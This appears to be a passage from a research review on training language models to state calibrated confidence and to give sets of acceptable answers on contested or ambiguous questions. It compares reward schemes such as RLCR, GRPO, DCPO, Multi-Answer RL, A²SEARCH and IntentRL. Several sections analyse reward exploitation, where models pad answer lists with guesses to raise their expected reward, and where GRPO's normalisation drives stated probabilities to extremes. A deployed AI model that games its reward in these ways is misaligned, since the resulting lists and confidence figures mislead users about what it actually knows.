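The RLCR experiments don't test the predictions about annotators. Each question has one accepted answer, and the model is uncertain because it lacks a paragraph or a fact, or can't solve the problem. The guessing game comes closer to testing them, because its outcomes are random even for a player who knows the probabilities. The low calibration error in that game supports the claim that a Brier reward can teach a model the odds from single random outcomes.

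The closest test using human judgements is *Judging with Confidence*, which trained models to predict what share of people would prefer one chatbot reply to another. The researchers collected one vote on each of 50,000 pairs and rewarded the model using the Brier score. They compared this with supervised training on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, so both methods used 50,000 votes. The table shows the average squared gap, on new pairs, between the share the model predicted and the actual share among ten votes.

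| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model, with reasoning | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Supervised, ten votes per pair | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Brier reward, one vote per pair | 0.076 | 0.089 |

Training on one vote per pair worked better than training on ten votes per pair with a tenth as many pairs, which is encouraging for developers with small budgets. But the comparison also changed the training method, so it doesn't prove that spreading the votes caused the better result. The remaining errors are also large, since a squared gap of 0.076 corresponds to a typical error of about 28 percentage points. Temperature scaling did nearly as well on Gemma.

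More importantly, all the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model playing randomly chosen characters, rather than from people. The experiment therefore shows that the method can learn a distribution of simulated opinions, which may be easier to predict than real ones. Lu and colleagues did use human votes, but they rewarded closeness to known vote shares. A direct test would train one model on majority keys and another on individual human votes, with the same Brier reward, and compare the probabilities they state. None of these studies ran that test, though existing datasets with many votes per item would be enough for it.

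### How GRPO can undo a proper scoring rule

Even with freshly drawn keys and a proper scoring rule, the training algorithm can produce extreme forecasts. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that GRPO can make a model extremely overconfident because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

The first experiment used a model so small that it was little more than a table. It was trained on 10,000 questions from 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers, and stated a probability between 1% and 99% for each question. The reward was the log score. With ordinary GRPO, the model learned to state 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Accuracy was 75% in both cases, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed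 the overconfidence.

They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether, in real biology experiments, suppressing one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The calibration error was 0.292 when the training algorithm divided by the standard deviation and 0.036 when it didn't. Training with PPO and RLOO, two algorithms that never do this division, gave errors of 0.038 and 0.040.

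The 60/40 comment shows the cause. Suppose each answer key is one randomly chosen annotator's vote, the reward is the negative Brier score, and the model samples forecasts of 50%, 60% and 70% for "offensive". GRPO scores all three against the same vote. If that vote is "offensive", the rewards are −0.25, −0.16 and −0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If it is "not offensive", they are −0.25, −0.36 and −0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The table shows each forecast's advantage.

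| Forecast | Vote is "offensive", before division | Vote is "not offensive", before division | Average before division | Average after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.083 | 0.117 | −0.003 | −0.23 |
| 60% | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| 70% | 0.077 | −0.123 | −0.003 | 0.16 |

The honest forecast has the highest average before GRPO's division, but a forecast of 70% has the highest average afterwards because GRPO divides the results of the minority's votes by a larger number.

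The effect gets worse as the forecasts rise. Under the Brier score, as in supervised training on single votes, each vote for "offensive" pushes the forecast q up in proportion to 1 − q, and each vote against pushes it down in proportion to q, so the two balance at 60%. When the forecasts are close together, the standard deviations have the same proportions, so dividing by them gives every vote equal strength. Sixty votes then push the forecast up and forty push it down whatever its current value, so it climbs to the maximum. In effect, the division turns the Brier score back into an accuracy reward.

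Leaving out the division solves the problem. Bereket and Leskovec show that the average advantage is then correct except for a constant factor, which is 3/4 for groups of four and close to 1 for large groups. The bias also occurs only when the answer key varies between groups for the same comment. Rewarding closeness to known annotator shares avoids it, because every group then has the same target.

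Other forecasting research also supports removing the division. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) had already tried this when training with the Brier score, because the division can shrink the rare, large penalties that train a model to be cautious. Damani and colleagues followed that example in RLCR. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a language model, to forecast events with and without the division, using the Brier score and the log score as rewards. Under both rewards, the division made the forecasts too extreme and worsened both scores, with no significant difference in accuracy. The Brier result fills a gap, because Bereket and Leskovec had trained only on the log score and examined the Brier score in a simulation.

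*Judging with Confidence* also used GRPO. If it kept the standard division, its results may understate how well a Brier reward works with single votes.

### Training the answer and the confidence separately

RLCR can reduce accuracy more on harder problems. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. When required to state its confidence, the model got 40.0% of the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, right after ordinary GRPO and 32.8% right after RLCR. On one set of programming problems, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7%. However, AIME has only 30 problems a year, and across all five mathematics tests the difference was less than one point (57.4% against 56.5%).

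Ma and colleagues blame a conflict between accuracy and calibration. Confident answers are more often right, so updates that make right answers more common also make confident answers more common, when an overconfident model needs to become less confident. This is consistent with the proof that RLCR favours both accuracy and honesty, because the proof describes the best possible model, while the conflict concerns the training steps towards it. The argument is incomplete, because it treats the model's accuracy as fixed when working out how to improve calibration. A model that gets more answers right becomes less overconfident even if its stated confidence stays the same.

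The formula for RLCR suggests another possible cause, which is that the reward for being right shrinks when a model honestly states low confidence. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer scores 2q points more than a wrong one. On a hard problem where the model states 10%, being right adds only 0.2 points, compared with 1 point under an accuracy reward.

DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization) applies the accuracy reward only to the words of the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward only to the stated confidence. The target for the confidence combines whether this answer was right with the share of the model's eight sampled answers that were right. Including the share makes the target less noisy.

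DCPO recovered most of the lost accuracy, scoring 41.6% on AIME 2024 and 31.4% on the programming problems. Its average calibration error on mathematics was 0.128, slightly below RLCR's 0.139. When the researchers stopped separating the rewards but kept the rest of the method, the error rose to 0.258 and average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%. This is good evidence that separating the rewards helps on problems with definite answers.

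On contested questions, DCPO would probably fail even with freshly drawn keys, because its confidence reward uses the absolute difference from the target instead of the squared difference. Once the model always answers "offensive", either all eight answers match the random annotator's vote or none do, so the target is 100% in 60% of cases and 0% in the rest. The model then gets the smallest average difference by stating 100% confidence, whereas the Brier score would reward it most for stating 60%. The Brier score can also be used with separate rewards. Damani and colleagues tested a version that applied it only to the discussion of possible mistakes and the confidence. On HotpotQA, this version kept an accuracy of 62.0% and had a calibration error of 0.08, which is worse than RLCR's 0.03 but far better than 0.37.

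In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) ask the model to state its confidence in its answer and, separately, its confidence in its reasoning. They subtract a penalty from the RLCR reward. If the answer is right, the penalty is the squared difference between the two confidences. If it is wrong, the penalty is the square of the confidence in the reasoning. Two weights set the strength of these penalties, which are meant to make the model state high confidence only when it is confident in both its answer and its reasoning.

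With Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, the calibration error on similar problems was 0.18, compared with 0.22 for RLCR and 0.40 for the accuracy reward. On other kinds of questions, the errors were 0.16, 0.20 and 0.50, respectively. Accuracy was 1 to 2 points higher than with RLCR and close to that of the accuracy reward. The gains over RLCR are small but fairly consistent, and a second model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern.

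The extra penalty has a side effect, however, because the combined reward is no longer proper. If both penalties have the same weight, λ, the best confidence to state in an answer with a chance p of being right is

p/(1 + λp(1 − p)).

For a 60% chance, that is 59% if λ is 0.1 but 48% if λ is 1. On the 60/40 comment with random keys, a large λ would therefore make the model understate how many people agree. A downward bias can look like good calibration on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident. But it can't explain the whole improvement, because using only the penalty for wrong answers, which removes the formula's bias, gave an error of 0.15 on other kinds of questions.

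### From a number to ordinary prose

A model trained with RLCR writes its verdict and then a number for its confidence. The reward doesn't require any change to the verdict's wording, so "this comment is offensive" can earn the full reward if a suitable number follows. None of these experiments measures whether the training also makes a model hedge more when a user asks an ordinary question without requesting a number.

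There is some evidence that training models to express confidence in words is no harder than training them to give numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* compared versions of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that hedged in words with one that produced a numerical confidence. All were about equally faithful to the model's underlying uncertainty. In Tao and colleagues' study of hedging language, fine-tuning a model to express doubt in words gave better confidence estimates on a set of factual questions than the usual method of asking for a number. But both studies trained models directly on the wording, so they don't show that learning one form carries over to the other.

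Conversation may add pressures that these tests leave out. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites one study in which models prioritized helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, and another in which they were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A model could therefore give sensible probabilities in the format it was trained on and still sound too certain in a difficult conversation.

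A developer can add a separate rewriting step instead of relying on transfer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a list of hedging expressions, each with a range of confidence levels that a group of language models assigned to it. The method gives a model the original reply and expressions that fit the desired confidence, and asks it to change the tone but keep the meaning. This could turn "offensive, 60%" into "this is probably offensive".

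For a contested comment, "about 60% of people would find this offensive" would be better, but the rewriting step can produce that sentence accurately only if the number is a share of people. If the number came from training on an answer key that records only the majority's answer, the same step would turn "offensive, 98%" into "this is almost certainly offensive", and different wording could not recover the disagreement.

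## Can a model be rewarded for giving every acceptable answer?

A developer can also ask the model for an answer set, a list of every acceptable answer. Whether training then makes the model show alternatives depends on how much reward it gets for giving only one acceptable answer.

*A²SEARCH* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) discusses a test question with two good answers: who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love"? The singer, Rodney Crowell, released music on more than one label. The test accepts only Warner Music Group, which owns one of them, but Sony Music Entertainment owns another. A developer who notices this could give a reward of 1 for either name and 0 for any other answer.

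Rewarding any acceptable answer stops training from penalizing a correct one, but a model that says "Warner" every time still gets the highest possible reward. As long as the model sometimes gives a wrong answer, training also widens any gap between how often it gives each of the two names, because common answers gain more probability than rare ones. Even if the model continues to give both names, each user sees only one of them. On the 60/40 comment, a developer who accepts both labels would give every verdict a reward of 1, so the model would learn nothing from the comment and keep whatever habit of firm verdicts it had learned elsewhere.

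The alternative is to give the model one point for each acceptable answer in its reply. If "Warner" and "Sony" are both acceptable, "Warner" earns 1 point and "Warner and Sony" earns 2, so the best reply contains both. But a model can easily fill its list with guesses, so this kind of reward needs some way to discourage that.

### Lists of a fixed length

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, prevent padding by fixing the number of answers. In Multi-Answer RL, the model reasons once and then must give exactly three different answers. It earns a point for each answer that is in the key, but repeating an answer forfeits all the points.

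They trained Qwen3-8B on three kinds of task. DDXPlus describes patients' symptoms and lists the plausible diagnoses for each patient. HotpotQA, with relevant paragraphs removed much like in the version used to test RLCR, has one accepted answer per question. MBPP contains short programming problems that many different programs can solve. For comparison, they took a model trained with an ordinary accuracy reward and either sampled it three times or asked it for three answers at once.

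| Task | Method | Coverage | Accuracy of one answer | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Single-answer training, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| Diagnosis | Single-answer training, asked for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| Diagnosis | Multi-Answer RL | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| HotpotQA | Single-answer training, sampled three times | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
| HotpotQA | Single-answer training, asked for three | 0.23 | 0.17 | 551 |
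| HotpotQA | Multi-Answer RL | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |
| Programming | Single-answer training, sampled three times | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
| Programming | Single-answer training, asked for three | 0.95 | 0.35 | 695 |
| Programming | Multi-Answer RL | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 |

The accuracy column scores only the first answer in a list, or a random one of the three samples. On diagnoses, training on lists raised coverage from 0.62 to 0.79 but lowered this accuracy from 0.50 to 0.42. The new reward may not have caused the drop, because accuracy was also 0.42 when the single-answer model was asked for three diagnoses. Listing alternatives seems to make the model worse at choosing its best answer.

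The coverage figures are hard to interpret. The paper's formula defines coverage as the share of the three listed answers that are in the key, but the figure for programming is 1.35, which must be a count because a share can't exceed 1. If the 0.79 for diagnoses were a share, the second and third answers would have to be acceptable almost every time, even though the first is acceptable only 42% of the time. The ranking of the methods is the same either way, but it's unclear how many acceptable diagnoses a typical list contains.

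On either reading, coverage does not measure how much of the key the model found. The key has nine diagnoses for one patient who was coughing up blood, so even a perfect list of three would leave out six. The trained model listed pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and tuberculosis, and the last two are in the key.

Some of the variety in the programs is also superficial. Puri and colleagues count two programs as different if their syntax trees differ. In their example, the model wrote three programs to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the three do it the same way, by turning the numbers into text and comparing the lengths.

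### A probability for each answer

Requiring a fixed number of answers is a problem when the number of acceptable answers varies. If a model must always give two labels, it will list "offensive" and "not offensive" both for the 60/40 comment and for one that everybody finds offensive. Its output would distinguish the two comments only if it included a probability for each answer.

The second version of Multi-Answer RL therefore extends RLCR to lists. The model states a confidence for each answer, and the reward is the number of acceptable answers it lists minus the average Brier score. Suppose the model lists Warner and Sony, and both are in the key. It earns 2 if it states 100% confidence in each, and 2 − (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 1.74 if it states 60% for Warner and 40% for Sony. Each confidence is an estimate of the chance that one answer is in the key, so the confidences don't have to add up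 to 100%.

As with RLCR, the confidences the model learns to state for the 60/40 comment depend on who sets the answer key. If the developer declares both labels acceptable, the model scores best by giving each label 100% confidence, so its stated confidences no longer show the 60/40 split.

To measure calibration for whole lists, Puri and colleagues count a list as right if it contains at least one acceptable answer. Where several answers can be acceptable, they calculate the list's confidence as if the answers were independent. A list of three answers with confidences of 40%, 30% and 30% gets a confidence of 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 71%. They then compute the expected calibration error (ECE) of the lists' confidences.

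| Task | List ECE, coverage reward only | List ECE, with Brier score | First-answer ECE, with Brier score | First-answer ECE, single-answer RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Programming | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

The diagnosis results are excellent, but they show only that the model accurately estimates how likely its list is to contain at least one acceptable answer. A model could have a list error of zero and still omit most of the acceptable answers every time.

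On HotpotQA, the Brier score hardly helped. The right answer was in the list less than 30% of the time, so the three confidences should usually have added up to far less than 100%. But the model tended strongly to make them add up to 100%, as if one of its guesses had to be right. In principle, the Brier score should correct this, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce replies that the model produces. If the confidences add up to about 100% in nearly all the sampled lists for a question, training has few lists with lower totals to reward. Puri and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

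### Finding answers that the key left out

DDXPlus comes with lists of diagnoses, but most question sets have only one accepted answer per question. *A²SEARCH* describes an automatic way to find the missing answers. Zhang and colleagues started with 49,938 questions and five existing models that can search Wikipedia. Each model tried each question 16 times, for about four million attempts in total.

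A language model then removed answers that meant the same as the accepted one. If none of a model's 16 attempts at a question matched the accepted answer, the researchers discarded all 16, reasoning that the model probably couldn't solve the question. Four other language models then checked whether the passages found during the search supported each remaining answer, and the researchers kept an answer if at least three models judged that it was supported. A final step merged different wordings of the same answer. People who checked a sample of 100 approved answers agreed with 96.

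This process found alternatives for 19% of the questions, including 28% of those from MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. Some alternatives reflect different readings of the question, as with Warner and Sony. Others differ only in precision. For example, one question asks where a woman's husband died, and the two answers are Constantinople and a palace in Constantinople. A user who gets only one of those answers misses much less than a user who gets only one of the record companies.

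The reward uses an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of listed answers that are in the key) with recall (the share of the key that the model listed). It equals

2 × correct answers / (answers listed + answers in the key).

If at least one answer is correct, the reward is 0.6 + 0.4 × F1. A properly formatted reply with no correct answer earns 0.1.

The researchers trained another model on the same questions with only the original keys, to test whether the extra answers helped. At seven billion parameters, the model trained on answer sets averaged an F1 of 48.4% on four sets of multi-step questions, compared with 44.4% for the one trained on the original keys. The gap was larger at three billion parameters, with 43.1% against 35.8%.

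Part of this gain may have little to do with ambiguity. The four tests still accept only one answer per question, and a model that is unsure which of two answers is right scores better by listing both. If each has a 40% chance of being right, naming one gives an expected F1 of 0.40 and naming both gives 0.53. AmbigQA is a better test because people have added alternative answers to its questions, for an average of 2.1 per question. The larger model's F1 on AmbigQA rose from 44.6% to 48.1% and its recall from 38.4% to 43.2%, which is a real improvement, though the model still misses more than half of the answers.

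### Explaining why the answers differ

A bare list such as "Tuberculosis, pneumonia, bronchitis" might mean that all three answers are acceptable, or that one is right and the model doesn't know which. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, remove this confusion by training a model to write the interpretation behind each answer.

In one example, a passage describes the history of Silesia. After a question about when Bohemia ruled there, the user asks, "What other state ruled it?" The ideal reply answers three readings of the question: Greater Moravia if the user means the state before Bohemia, the early Polish state if they mean the one after, and the Holy Roman Empire if they mean the ruler in the 14th century. The user can then pick the intended reading without another round of conversation.

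IntentRL rewards recall if the key contains several answers. If the key contains only one, it rewards precision, so every extra answer lowers the reward. The model can give up to five answers, and the software matches each one to at most one answer in the key, so repeating an answer earns nothing. The key doesn't need to contain the interpretations, and the model isn't told which reward will apply.

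The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two datasets. Abg-CoQA contains conversations like the one about Silesia. Ambrosia contains requests for information from a database, which the model answers by writing a query. In "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", for example, the budget might or might not apply to the horror films. The table shows how often the model found every answer in the key for an ambiguous question, and what share of its answers to clear questions was correct.

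| Training | Abg-CoQA: all answers found | Abg-CoQA: precision on clear questions | Ambrosia: all answers found | Ambrosia: precision on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only instructions | 45.5% | 40.6% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.3% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| IntentRL | 61.0% | 40.7% | 74.1% | 74.7% |

The IntentRL model trained on Ambrosia found every answer for 49% of the questions in AmbiQT, a third dataset that the researchers did not use for training, compared with 9% for the supervised model. The reward therefore seems to have taught a skill that carries over to other databases. Much larger models did badly without this training. GPT-5.4 found every answer for at most 16% of Ambrosia's ambiguous questions, although this comparison favours IntentRL, which was trained on questions of the same kind, while GPT-5.4 was given only instructions.

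Saparina and Lapata also found that asking the untrained model the same question several times did not reveal the alternatives. On Ambrosia, ten answers to the same ambiguous question never included all the valid queries. On Abg-CoQA, ten answers covered the whole key for 19% of ambiguous questions, compared with 11% for a single answer. A model can therefore be consistent because it always uses the same reading, even when the question has several.

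Three people judged the written interpretations for 30 ambiguous questions from each dataset and found that about nine in ten fitted the accompanying answers. Some of those that didn't fit were vague, such as "The question is ambiguous".

For the 60/40 comment, a model answering in this style might write "offensive if any swearing counts, not offensive if only insults count". This would help if people disagree because they define "offensive" differently. It would help less if they share a definition but react differently to the comment, because the question would then have only one meaning.

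### How each reward discourages padding

The next table compares the rewards for longer and shorter lists. The "any answer" column gives full credit to a reply that contains at least one acceptable answer. The other two columns use the formulas from *A²SEARCH* and IntentRL.

| Answers in the key | Reply | Any answer | F1 reward | Recall or precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | One of them | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
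| Two | Both | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two | Both, plus three wrong | 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| One | That answer | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One | That answer, plus one wrong | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| One | That answer, plus four wrong | 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 100% to Warner being in the key and a probability of d to Sony being there too. Leaving Sony out when it is in the key lowers the F1 reward by 0.13, and so does adding it when it isn't. Either mistake lowers the IntentRL reward by 0.50. Under either reward, the model should therefore add Sony if d is above 50%.

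The F1 reward is less effective when the model doesn't know the answer. Any correct answer lifts the reward from 0.1 to at least 0.6, so the model can raise its expected reward by listing many guesses. Suppose the key has one answer and the model has five guesses, each with a 20% chance of being right. The reward averages 0.28 for giving one guess and is 0.73 for giving all five. The list would reflect the model's ignorance, but it could look just like a list of five acceptable answers.

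Zhang and colleagues found little sign of excessively long lists of answers. Their seven-billion-parameter model gave an average of 1.51 answers per question. The training keys averaged at most 1.39, counting every alternative that passed the checks, so the model may be slightly padding its lists. But the test questions were different, and some of them probably have more valid answers.

IntentRL discourages padding only on clear questions. It doesn't penalise wrong answers on ambiguous ones, so a model that recognises the ambiguity would do best to fill all five answer slots. On the 30 ambiguous questions in each human check, the trained model gave an average of only 2.7 answers on Abg-CoQA and 3.1 on Ambrosia, compared with 2.2 and 2.3 in the answer keys for such questions. Only 53.5% of its answers to ambiguous Abg-CoQA questions were correct. An F1 reward on ambiguous questions would penalise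 the extra answers.

The reward does penalise padding on clear questions, yet the precision of 40.7% on Abg-CoQA means that the model gave roughly two answers to each one. The training mix probably explains much of this. Only 11% of the original Abg-CoQA training questions are ambiguous, but the researchers repeated these until they outnumbered clear questions by three to one. This multiplied the odds that a training question was ambiguous by about 23. A model that should add a second answer when the chance of ambiguity in the training mix is above 50% will therefore add one when the chance in the original data is above about 4%. On Ambrosia, where ambiguous questions were more common in the original data, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 13%, and the model padded less.

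Without the repetition, precision on clear questions rose to 82% on both datasets, but the model found every answer for only 15.5% of ambiguous questions on Abg-CoQA and 9.2% on Ambrosia. Saparina and Lapata blame the training algorithm, which learns more readily from easy, common examples. A single answer may also be the best policy for a model that can rarely be more than 50% sure a question is ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata argue that giving extra interpretations is better than silently choosing a wrong one when safety is at stake. That is reasonable for a dangerous request, but a user who asks a clear question and gets two answers may wrongly conclude that the matter is open.

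Fixing the length of the list removes the decision about how many answers to give, but longer lists still include more unacceptable answers. Puri and colleagues also trained models to list two, three, four or five diagnoses. The share of acceptable diagnoses fell from 78% with two to 62% with five. On average, a list of two therefore had about 1.6 acceptable diagnoses and 0.4 unacceptable ones, while a list of five had about 3.1 and 1.9.

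### Where do the answer sets come from?

A coverage reward trains a model to reproduce whatever set of answers the developer supplies. Disagreement among annotators is a convenient source of several answers. But if a single vote puts an answer in the set, the set grows with the number of annotators. A label that 3% of people choose, perhaps by mistake, has a 14% chance of appearing among five votes and a 95% chance among a hundred.

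It would be more direct to ask each person to mark every answer they find reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call this a response set, as opposed to a forced choice of one answer. The following four groups of 100 people would all split 60/40 if they had to choose one label for a comment:

| Accept only "offensive" | Accept only "not offensive" | Accept either | How those who accept either vote | Total who accept "offensive" | Total who accept "not offensive" |
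|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0 | – | 60 | 40 |
| 45 | 25 | 30 | Half each way | 75 | 55 |
| 20 | 0 | 80 | Half each way | 100 | 80 |
| 0 | 40 | 60 | All "offensive" | 60 | 100 |

In the first group, everyone thinks one of the labels is wrong. In the third, most people would accept either. In the fourth, "offensive" wins the vote, although "not offensive" is the only label everyone accepts. A developer can't tell from the votes alone which labels belong in the set.

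The difference also affects which AI judge a developer chooses to grade other models. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Developers usually pick the judge that agrees best with people's forced choices, but judges picked this way performed up to 31% worse than those picked by comparing response sets.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), used eight models and measured performance on two practical tasks, deciding which outputs to block and estimating how common a property such as toxicity is. The models resolved doubtful cases very differently from one another. In ratings of summary fluency, the estimated chance that a judge that chose the negative rating would also accept the positive one ranged from 10% to 53%. Two judges could therefore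 find the same ratings reasonable but choose differently when forced to pick one, and the usual procedure would count this as a real disagreement.

The researchers simulated the human response sets in that version because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed various chances that a person who had chosen the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. For the 60/40 comment, a 30% chance means that 12 of the 40 people who voted "not offensive" would also accept "offensive", raising acceptance of that label from 60% to 72%. If a website blocks comments that at least 70% of people would accept calling offensive, whether it blocks this one depends entirely on the assumed chance.

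The simulations also kept this chance the same for every item in a task, although people presumably accept both labels more often for a borderline comment than for an obvious slur. The experiments show how badly forced choices could mislead a developer, but the actual damage depends on how often real people would accept more than one answer. Finding this out may not require many extra ratings. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for all of them, though marking every reasonable answer may take each person more effort.

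### Who decides what counts as acceptable?

Even with response sets from everyone, somebody has to decide what share of people must accept an answer for it to count. If the cut-off is half, only "offensive" is acceptable for the first group in the table, and both labels are acceptable for the other three. If it is 70%, the first group has no acceptable answer, the second has only "offensive", the third has both, and the fourth has only "not offensive". Guerdan and colleagues treat such cut-offs as policy decisions. The choice of raters also matters, since a label that most of one community accepts may fall below the cut-off in a larger population.

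In *A²SEARCH*, software makes these decisions. Its four checking models judge each answer separately, which is closer to a response set than to a forced choice. But they judge only answers that at least one of the five search models produced, so the set can't include a good answer that all five missed. The method also never checks whether the original key is correct. If the key is wrong and a search model gives the right answer in all 16 attempts, the researchers' filter treats that answer as a sign of incompetence and discards it.

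A set of answers also doesn't show how much support each one has. The patient who was coughing up blood also had a fever, chills and a cough. The answer key for that case includes pneumonia and tuberculosis, but also acid reflux and stable angina, and the coverage reward gives equal credit for each. A doctor would want to know which are likely and which are merely possible. Similarly, a list containing "offensive" and "not offensive" is the same whether the public splits 60/40 or 95/5.

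Probabilities could restore some of this information if, each time a comment comes up in training, the developer uses as the key the set of labels that one randomly chosen person accepts. Under the Brier score, the best confidence for each label is then the share of people who accept it. For the second group in the table, that would be 75% for "offensive" and 55% for "not offensive", which shows both the disagreement and the overlap. Puri and colleagues' reward could be used for this unchanged, but their experiments used fixed keys.

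### Answers that nobody can list

The method works best when software can check each answer exactly. In Ambrosia, two queries count as the same if they return the same data. Answers in ordinary language are harder to check. To compute rewards quickly on Abg-CoQA, Saparina and Lapata counted shared words, and by that measure "Poland" scores zero against "The early Polish state". Training can therefore treat a correct answer as an unnecessary extra because it is worded differently.

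Some questions also have too many answers. About 7% of the questions in AmbigQA have more than five interpretations, and one has 41. Saparina and Lapata suggest that asking the user to clarify may be better in such cases. Requests for recommendations, such as the film requests Li and colleagues studied, are even more open-ended, because asking more people would keep adding new titles. No list of acceptable replies could be complete for a request such as "write a fair summary of the arguments about immigration", so a developer would have to go back to a reward model or an AI judge.

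## When is a hedge better than a verdict?

Training can push a model towards giving one answer or several, so a developer needs some idea of when each is better. A moderator who has to delete a comment or leave it up can't act on an answer that lists both "offensive" and "not offensive", but a student who asks what "privacy" means may learn more from three definitions than from one.

### The case for leaving a question open

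In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue that a single confident answer can do harm even when it is reasonable. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model settles on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the ways people normally argue about what the term should mean. The definition covers double meanings and unclear boundaries, but not words whose intended sense is obvious from the context.

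Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the word's ordinary meaning. ChatGPT answered yes and gave a tidy explanation, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues are less concerned with this inconsistency than with the assumption that there was one correct answer. "Landscaping" can mean changing how land looks, maintaining natural features, or altering an environment more generally. A judge would ordinarily compare these definitions, choose one, and publish reasons that others can criticise or challenge on appeal. ChatGPT's answer also depended on a choice of definition, but it looked like a fact about English.

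In 2023, an Iowa school district that had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts" asked ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having people review each book. The Bible is an obvious borderline case, but staff who get only a "yes" or "no" won't learn that from the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that users in this position may need a short explanation of why the case could go either way.

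A model's verdict on a contested question can do harm at three levels. The first is the process of reaching a judgement. People may stop deliberating, students may not develop their own judgement, and the power to settle meanings may pass from accountable officials to AI companies. The second is the answer itself, which can hide reasonable alternatives or present the model's values as neutral. A manager who asks which applicant is most "qualified" gets a name, without learning whether the model valued productivity or leadership. The third is society as a whole. If social scientists use a model's "toxic" labels as ground truth, its reading of the word shapes later research, and if most models share that reading, other readings may fade. Vague wording can also hold a coalition together, as in treaty clauses that each side reads differently, and a model that picks one meaning can break the agreement.

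People and institutions often settle ambiguous questions with a single answer too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are different because one model answers a huge number of people, who often treat its reply as final and usually have nobody to appeal to.

The paper describes its contribution as conceptual, in the hope that others will measure the harms. Its examples show that models give single answers to open questions, but not how often anyone reasons worse as a result. It also cites an experiment in which several models applied a rule about benefiting humanity and disagreed in 85% of scenarios. The paper interprets this as a sign of reasonable moral disagreement, though some of the disagreement could be error.

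Some experimental evidence suggests that people are less willing to leave a question open when an answer is readily available. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could decline to answer. Without AI, they declined 36% of the time in one experiment and 44% in another, and they declined substantially less often when they could ask an AI. Paying them for accuracy did not restore their willingness to decline, and AI advice nearly doubled their confidence. But the questions had right answers, so the results may not carry over to disputed words like "landscaping".

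Gur-Arieh and colleagues also accept that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful. The judge must eventually decide what "landscaping" means, because the insurer either pays or it doesn't. They object to a model's verdict replacing the deliberation that should come before the ruling.

### When the crowd is wrong

When people may simply be mistaken, how much they agree is a less reliable guide to how confident a model should be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that badly written instructions misled all the annotators in the same way. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, even a unanimous vote of a thousand people can't justify more than 90% confidence. But independent mistakes cancel out, so a 60 to 40 vote could justify near-certainty. A model that turns "60% of people think so" into "there is a 60% chance that it is true" could be far too cautious or far too confident,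 and the vote alone isn't enough to tell which.

When a question has a discoverable answer, the natural remedy is to ask experts. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) compared the original labels of 50 medical images with the judgement of an independent panel of radiologists, who disagreed with the label on 28 of them. The study measured how often people wrongly accepted an AI's advice. Judged by the original labels, the rate was 15.6%, falling to 11.4% when 23 ambiguous images were excluded. Some of the apparent overtrust in the AI was therefore concentrated on images where the right answer was in doubt.

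Experts can correct an answer key if they have the right expertise, but they don't always supply a verdict. Radiologists are trained to recognise disease, but no training settles how offended other people should be. The people who wrote a website's rules may be the best judges of whether a comment breaks them, but they have no special authority over whether readers will mind it.

A model should distinguish "people disagree" from "I don't know". A bare "60%" could mean either, so the user can't tell whether to look for more information or choose between competing values.

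### False balance

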